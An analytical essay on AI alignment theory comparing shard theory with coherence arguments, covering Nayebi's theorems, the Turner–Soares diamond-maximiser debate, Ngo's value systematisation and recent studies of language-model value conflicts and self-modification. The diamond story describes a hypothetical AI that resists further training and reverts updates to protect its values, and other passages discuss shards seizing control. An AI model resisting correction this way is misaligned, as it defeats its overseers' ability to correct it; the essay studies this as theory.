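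In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed a limit on average regret instead of competence on every goal, and asked what an agent must remember. Suppose two patients look the same today, but their histories give one an 80 per cent chance of relapse and the other a 20 per cent chance. An agent bets on whether each will relapse. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will win half its bets on average, however it chooses. An agent that remembers the difference can win 80 per cent. Low regret therefore requires a memory that separates histories when the best bets on them are confident and opposite.

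Nayebi's result comes closer to a claim about internals, since something in the system has to carry the information forward. But a lookup table with a row for every history also meets the condition, because it must keep track of the history to find the right row. The result limits what the memory can discard but doesn't establish how the agent uses what it keeps.

The same holds for a result that might appear to favour shards. Nayebi proves that an agent tested on several distinct blocks of tasks must have "informational modularity", which means that its memory preserves the distinctions that matter within each block, not that it has a separate component for each. If the right response to the same test varies with a hidden condition, the agent must also keep track of that condition. Shard theorists would expect this sensitivity to context, but a maximiser also needs information about its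 circumstances.

Nayebi's theorem on convergence has a similar limit. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember nothing unnecessary, must draw the same distinctions between histories, even if they encode them differently. The agents converge on what they need to predict but could still have different values, so the theorem need not count against shard theory's claim that training history has large effects.

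Competent behaviour does not even determine all of an agent's predictions. An agent that always bets on the more likely outcome will make the same bet whether that outcome has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi constructs environments in which, for this reason, perfect betting does not determine the probabilities the agent assigns, then shows that an observer can recover them by also offering lotteries with known odds. More generally, no test can force an agent to draw a distinction that does not affect its performance on that test.

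### What the two sides can take from the theorems

Pessimists can infer that an AI which succeeds at long and varied tasks will have information about the consequences of its actions, at least where its tasks depend on them. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model could in principle support any well-defined objective. An AI with an unintended goal would then be unlikely to fail for lack of knowledge about how its environment works. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that abilities will carry over to new situations better than good behaviour will. The theorems support the part about abilities but not the part about good behaviour, because they contain no premise about how an AI acquires its own goals.

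To conclude that a system searches internally, a pessimist also needs a claim about how systems with limited memory and time come to use their knowledge. The Sokoban experiments provide some evidence about this, but only by looking inside a network. A system's behaviour and size together make search more plausible for tasks that demand long chains of new decisions, and the theorems make it more plausible still by showing that the necessary information is available. None of this shows that the search serves a single goal.

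Shard theorists can accept all of these results, because their theory already includes world models. Many shards could use the same model while steering behaviour toward different goals.

The regret bound rules out some collections of shards. Suppose a delivery robot has a shard that makes it abandon its errands whenever a charging point is in view. The robot will do badly on every goal whose best route passes a charging point, so it will not meet the bound for those goals. A robot that does meet the bound must have shards that rarely interfere with an assigned task, or that give way to the task when they conflict with it. But the bound applies only while someone is giving the robot goals of the kind in the theorem. It leaves open what the robot would do with no errand to run, and whether its shards would still give way if an errand required the robot to let someone replace those shards.

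## What becomes of shards when an agent reflects

An agent that understands its own shards can ask whether it wants to keep them. Turner and Soares both expect capable AI systems to reach this point and to become more coherent as a result. They disagree about which of the original values would remain, and in 2022 they debated this in detail, using the example of an imaginary AI that makes diamonds.

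### A curriculum for diamonds

Researchers at MIRI had posed the problem of designing an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. The goal is simple, so one can study how to give an AI a chosen goal without first deciding what people value. Turner chose an easier version in which the AI only has to make a great many diamonds. Because diamonds were the only aim, his story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. He did not think advanced AI would arise this way, and he made up many of the details. He wanted to show that ordinary training could plausibly produce a value that lasts.

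The training has four stages:

1. A large network learns concepts, including that of a diamond, by predicting its data. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds.
2. Trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects.
3. The tasks become harder and include mazes and games of chess. Each one ends with a diamond and a reward.
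4. Trainers offer gambles. They penalise the AI for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average.

In the second stage, the presence of a diamond should be the main difference between rewarded approaches and the rest. This stage comes early, before the AI knows it is in training, so that it cannot behave well merely to protect some other goal. The diamond shard begins as something like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it". Every task in the third stage strengthens it, whereas only mazes strengthen a maze-solving shard, and it comes to be active in most situations. The AI also acquires weaker shards for games, human approval and reward, and one for power, which is useful in many tasks.

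Eventually the AI learns to predict its own behaviour, including what triggers its shards. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when he can see a bag of them. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past the bag. With this self-knowledge, the AI can see that further training might weaken its interest in diamonds. Because its diamond shard governs most of its decisions, the AI rejects proposed changes that would lead to fewer diamonds. It can also test updates on a copy of itself and return to an earlier version if its values drift.

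In the last part of the story, the shards bargain with each other. Suppose the AI always stops to look at a nearby diamond, even when this means missing a brief chance to acquire 100 others. A policy of collecting the 100 first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would serve both the looking shard and the acquiring shard. Many such bargains give the AI what Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, calls a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". He thus predicts that shards can turn into the kind of maximiser that coherence arguments describe, and for much the same reason, which is that incoherence is wasteful.

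### Soares's objection

Soares agreed that the AI would have shards but doubted that its interest in diamonds would survive. He thought that training only about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that training requiring thought would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI's interest in diamonds might itself be a set of interests in similar things, such as glitter or stones cut in a certain style.

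His main objection was that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about himself might decide to care more about people he can't see, but he might just as easily decide to care about each person no more than he would if the situation were described abstractly.

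Suppose he gives a life in front of him a weight of 10 and a distant life a weight of 1. He could change both weights to 10, both to 1, or both to 4. Each choice would make him consistent, and no money-pump argument favours one over the others. He could also keep the original weights and be consistent, if he counts distance as part of the outcome. We can't predict which he will choose from coherence arguments alone, because the choice depends on how he reflects.

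Soares added that the strength of a feeling is a poor guide to whether it will last. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only faint unease about it, and still stop after thinking it over. He expected the AI to fill the universe with whatever best satisfied its learned correlates of the training objective, and thought this would probably not be diamond.

### When a shard can protect itself

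Turner replied that his curriculum did require thought, and that the AI might learn to value the near misses as well as real diamonds. His central answer was that a strong diamond shard would bid against adopting any utility function that led to no diamonds, and so act as a veto. He also thought the mocking example was unusual because its two values directly oppose each other. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples compete only for materials and energy, so they can trade, perhaps by using different comets. But he accepted that powerful shards might remove one that opposed them, and he still took Soares's worry seriously.

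The veto works only if the shard is active when the AI decides what to become. In the example with three rooms, a shard that was inactive in one room had no influence on choices made there, even when those choices affected what it bid for. Turner accepts this condition, saying that a shard must be active broadly, and during reflection, for the agent to retain it.

The shard's concept of a diamond must also be right in circumstances that training never covered. Turner has a good answer to the worry that the AI might seek out objects that merely fool its diamond detector. A person who values time with friends does not plan to daydream about them, because he can foresee that he would be alone. This answer does not help if the AI's concept of a diamond includes some other crystal that it never met in training. The AI could then fill the universe with that crystal, and no shard would bid against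 the plan. Turner expects the AI to have a concept like ours and to steer towards typical diamonds, however it classifies borderline cases. One reader thought that even occasional labelling errors could prevent the AI from learning such a concept, because an AI that learned what its trainers call a diamond would earn more reward than one that learned what a diamond is.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that an AI will use its current preferences to choose its future ones. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will see no flaw in this goal, because pursuing it leads to such cheesecakes. Turner's AI keeps its interest in diamonds for the same reason. The two sides draw different conclusions from this shared premise partly because they expect the AI to have different values when it starts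 to reflect.

The premise is also less informative when an agent's preferences conflict, because they then don't determine what the agent should change. The essay says that small differences at this stage can lead to very different results. It gives the example of people its authors know who trace their outlook on life to one thought they had at about age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought two days later. Shard theorists expect this kind of path dependence in training, and here it continues in the agent's own thinking.

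The two sides' views are even closer in the essay's example of curiosity. Curiosity leads an agent to seek information without calculating what the information is worth. A more capable AI could do the calculation, and might therefore delete the impulse unless the AI had become attached to being curious. This is close to Turner's condition that a shard must be active during reflection. Both sides therefore think a value lasts only if something in the agent defends it when the agent reflects. They disagree about how many of the values we want an AI to keep will be defended this way. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even surprising early success in giving an AI humane goals might be "undone in an afternoon".

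Soares distinguishes his predictions about mechanism from those about behaviour. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he expects the first artificial minds to be piles of interconnected kludges, with no separate part that holds the goal. A shard theorist could agree with nearly all of this. He also predicts that a mature superintelligence will be oriented around a particular goal, "at least behaviorally". He guesses that its internals will be neatly organised too, but treats this as a further claim.

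Some readers questioned the behavioural prediction. One observed that people, the only general intelligences we know, seem to remain uncertain about their goals. Another doubted that a superintelligence needs a particular behavioural goal to be stable under reflection. This reader thought that an AI whose kludges mostly favoured some outcome X might or might not end up pursuing X. Soares answered that the AI would probably fail to pursue X if its inclination came from naive training. He thought one could be perhaps 90 per cent confident of this, but not 99.9 per cent, and said he was pessimistic about AI because there were many separate ways to fail.

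### How some shards gain control

According to the fifth thesis on Chan's list, shards that pursue goals strategically will come to control the agent. A shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop. The shard for sweets then never becomes active, so it gets no reinforcement, while the health shard keeps getting stronger.

Chan gives a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows a shard with a probability given by the softmax of the scores. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises the strategic shard's score by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the agent follows the other shard about 5 per cent of the time. If the rise is 5 instead, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time.

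This thesis narrows the gap between shard theory and coherence arguments, because an agent controlled by one shard, or by a few that cooperate, will act more consistently across situations. It also adds a mechanism, missing from coherence arguments, by which consistency could increase even if nobody tried to exploit the agent. But the thesis is about how the winning shards operate, and a shard can be strategic whatever it wants. In Turner's story, the shard for power is active in most situations and might grow at the expense of the shard for diamonds. Among the dangers the AI has to guard against, he lists some of the shards suddenly seizing control.

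Chan was unsure whether growing coherence would look more like a power grab or like shards merging and reconciling. Either could produce a consistent agent. After a merger, a weak shard for kindness would still somewhat affect the agent's behavior, whereas after a power grab it might have no effect.

### Simpler values and lost ones

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent could lose values without open conflict between them, by coming to see them as special cases of simpler and broader values. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about total welfare. Similarly, an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions.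 The AI might reason its way to the new value, or gradient descent might produce the change because it favours simple solutions.

How far the process goes depends on how the agent weighs simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals. He says discussions of shards tend to overlook how much an agent could lose. Negotiations might lead to coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

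Turner's veto might not prevent this. An honesty shard should bid against becoming a liar, but the person in Ngo's example never considers a plan to abandon honesty. He comes to believe that honesty was always about welfare, and only later finds that honesty, understood this way, permits lies.

A commenter asked why an agent would do this. If it cares about X, Y and Z and discovers a principle W that explains all three, the commenter argued, it has no reason to start caring about W instead. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts. A person with one rule against lying and another against causing harm may have no procedure for cases where he must break one, and a capable mind would notice this and try to fix it. The commenter replied that people do choose in such cases, as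 if they were adding up the strengths of their values.

The commenter also described a way to simplify values without changing behaviour. A psychopath might love money and power and also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. If the thrill never outweighs what he would lose, he can drop it from his deliberations and act exactly as before. A shard could disappear from an agent's internals in the same way without changing the agent's behaviour. The honesty case is different because the person's choices change.

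Ngo does not think systematisation must end in disaster. He doubts it would lead to an AI that fills the universe with some tiny molecular shape, because the AI's earlier values would count against such an alien goal. He also expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than people, since larger networks have less need to simplify. "Maximising human flourishing" might not be much more complicated than "maximising power" to an AI that already has concepts at many scales. He acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

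Ngo later complained that shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of agents as rational maximisers that they neglected the most interesting question, "how do rational agents emerge from collections of shards?" Another participant said that the theory doesn't explain how simple reflexes become shards that negotiate like rational agents. On this view, the theory still has to explain rational agency, now in the shards rather than in the whole agent.

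Turner objected that he had once written about the question in some detail, and he mentioned the diamond story as a less closely related discussion of how shards might converge on a utility function. He had earlier agreed with the other participant that there was a substantial gap. He said he had got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important to him, because he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several situational shards. He later found some evidence that they do in the maze-solving network. But that network did not reflect on its goals, so the study does not bear on how shards combine when an agent reflects.

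### How language models settle conflicts now

Language models already face conflicts between trained values, for instance when a truthful answer would hurt the user's feelings. The literature review in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes that models have structured priorities in such cases, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models tended to give less priority to values concerned with society as a whole and more to practical and personal ones. Shard theorists would expect this sort of dependence on context.

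*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) looks inside the network for a single scale that covers all of a model's values. On such a scale, if honesty outweighs helpfulness by 2 points and helpfulness outweighs brevity by 1, honesty should outweigh brevity by 3. In five models, measurements of internal activations predicted the outcome of conflicts between pairs of values that were not used to fit the measurements. The predictions worked better for some values than for others, and failed for values with few links to the rest. The models therefore seem to have something between a single scale and a set of unrelated influences. But settling a conflict in one answer does not by itself change a model's values, so these results describe the state from which reflection would start.

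Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to studying reflection by letting six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model could draft a new version, test it in conversations with a copy, and adopt it or declare that it had finished. Depending on the run, he told the model to make itself happier, to make itself better, or to do as it liked.

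Two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine, and in a run that Stroganov extended, it went on revising for 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained through many revisions. On its face, this counts against the idea that reflection quickly removes values such as curiosity.

The evidence is weak, however. Stroganov notes that he measured what the prompts said, not what the models did. The models' weights also stayed the same throughout, so what they had learned in training could restore a value that a revision had dropped. Reflection may also have contributed little to the stability. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports that models which evaluate their own reasoning without outside information tend to rephrase their earlier conclusions, so a model could repeat its commitment to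 honesty 100 times without examining it.

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that advanced systems built from language models will probably come to reason about their goals unless developers change their approach. It allows that training on goals supplied by users might make a system keep adopting such goals as its own. Such a system might be coherent during each task without ever settling on a goal that lasts across tasks.

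In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that current systems' fairly safe behaviour in new situations may already come from a tangle of strange drives. If so, strange drives do not always lead to bad results when circumstances change. He accepts that such drives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. Soares, who worries most about AIs reworking their own minds, could also reply that current systems cannot yet do this.

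### What would favour each side

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent some control over its own values. They could train several dozen copies of an agent to collect a certain gem in a rich simulated world, and check that the gem strongly influenced the copies' decisions across many tasks. They would then let each copy choose its further training data, while varying incidental details such as which conflict between its goals it considered first. Afterwards they would offer each copy a choice between the real gem and an imitation that had never appeared in training.

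The result would favour Turner if nearly all the copies became more consistent and still worked to obtain real gems. It would favour Soares if copies that began with equally strong interests in the gem became consistent collectors of different things, or if most copies turned to the imitation. If the copies reflected at length without becoming more consistent, both Turner and Soares would have been wrong about what reflection does. A result favouring Turner would be less conclusive than one favouring Soares, because an agent simple enough to study safely might not be able to change itself in the ways Soares has in mind.
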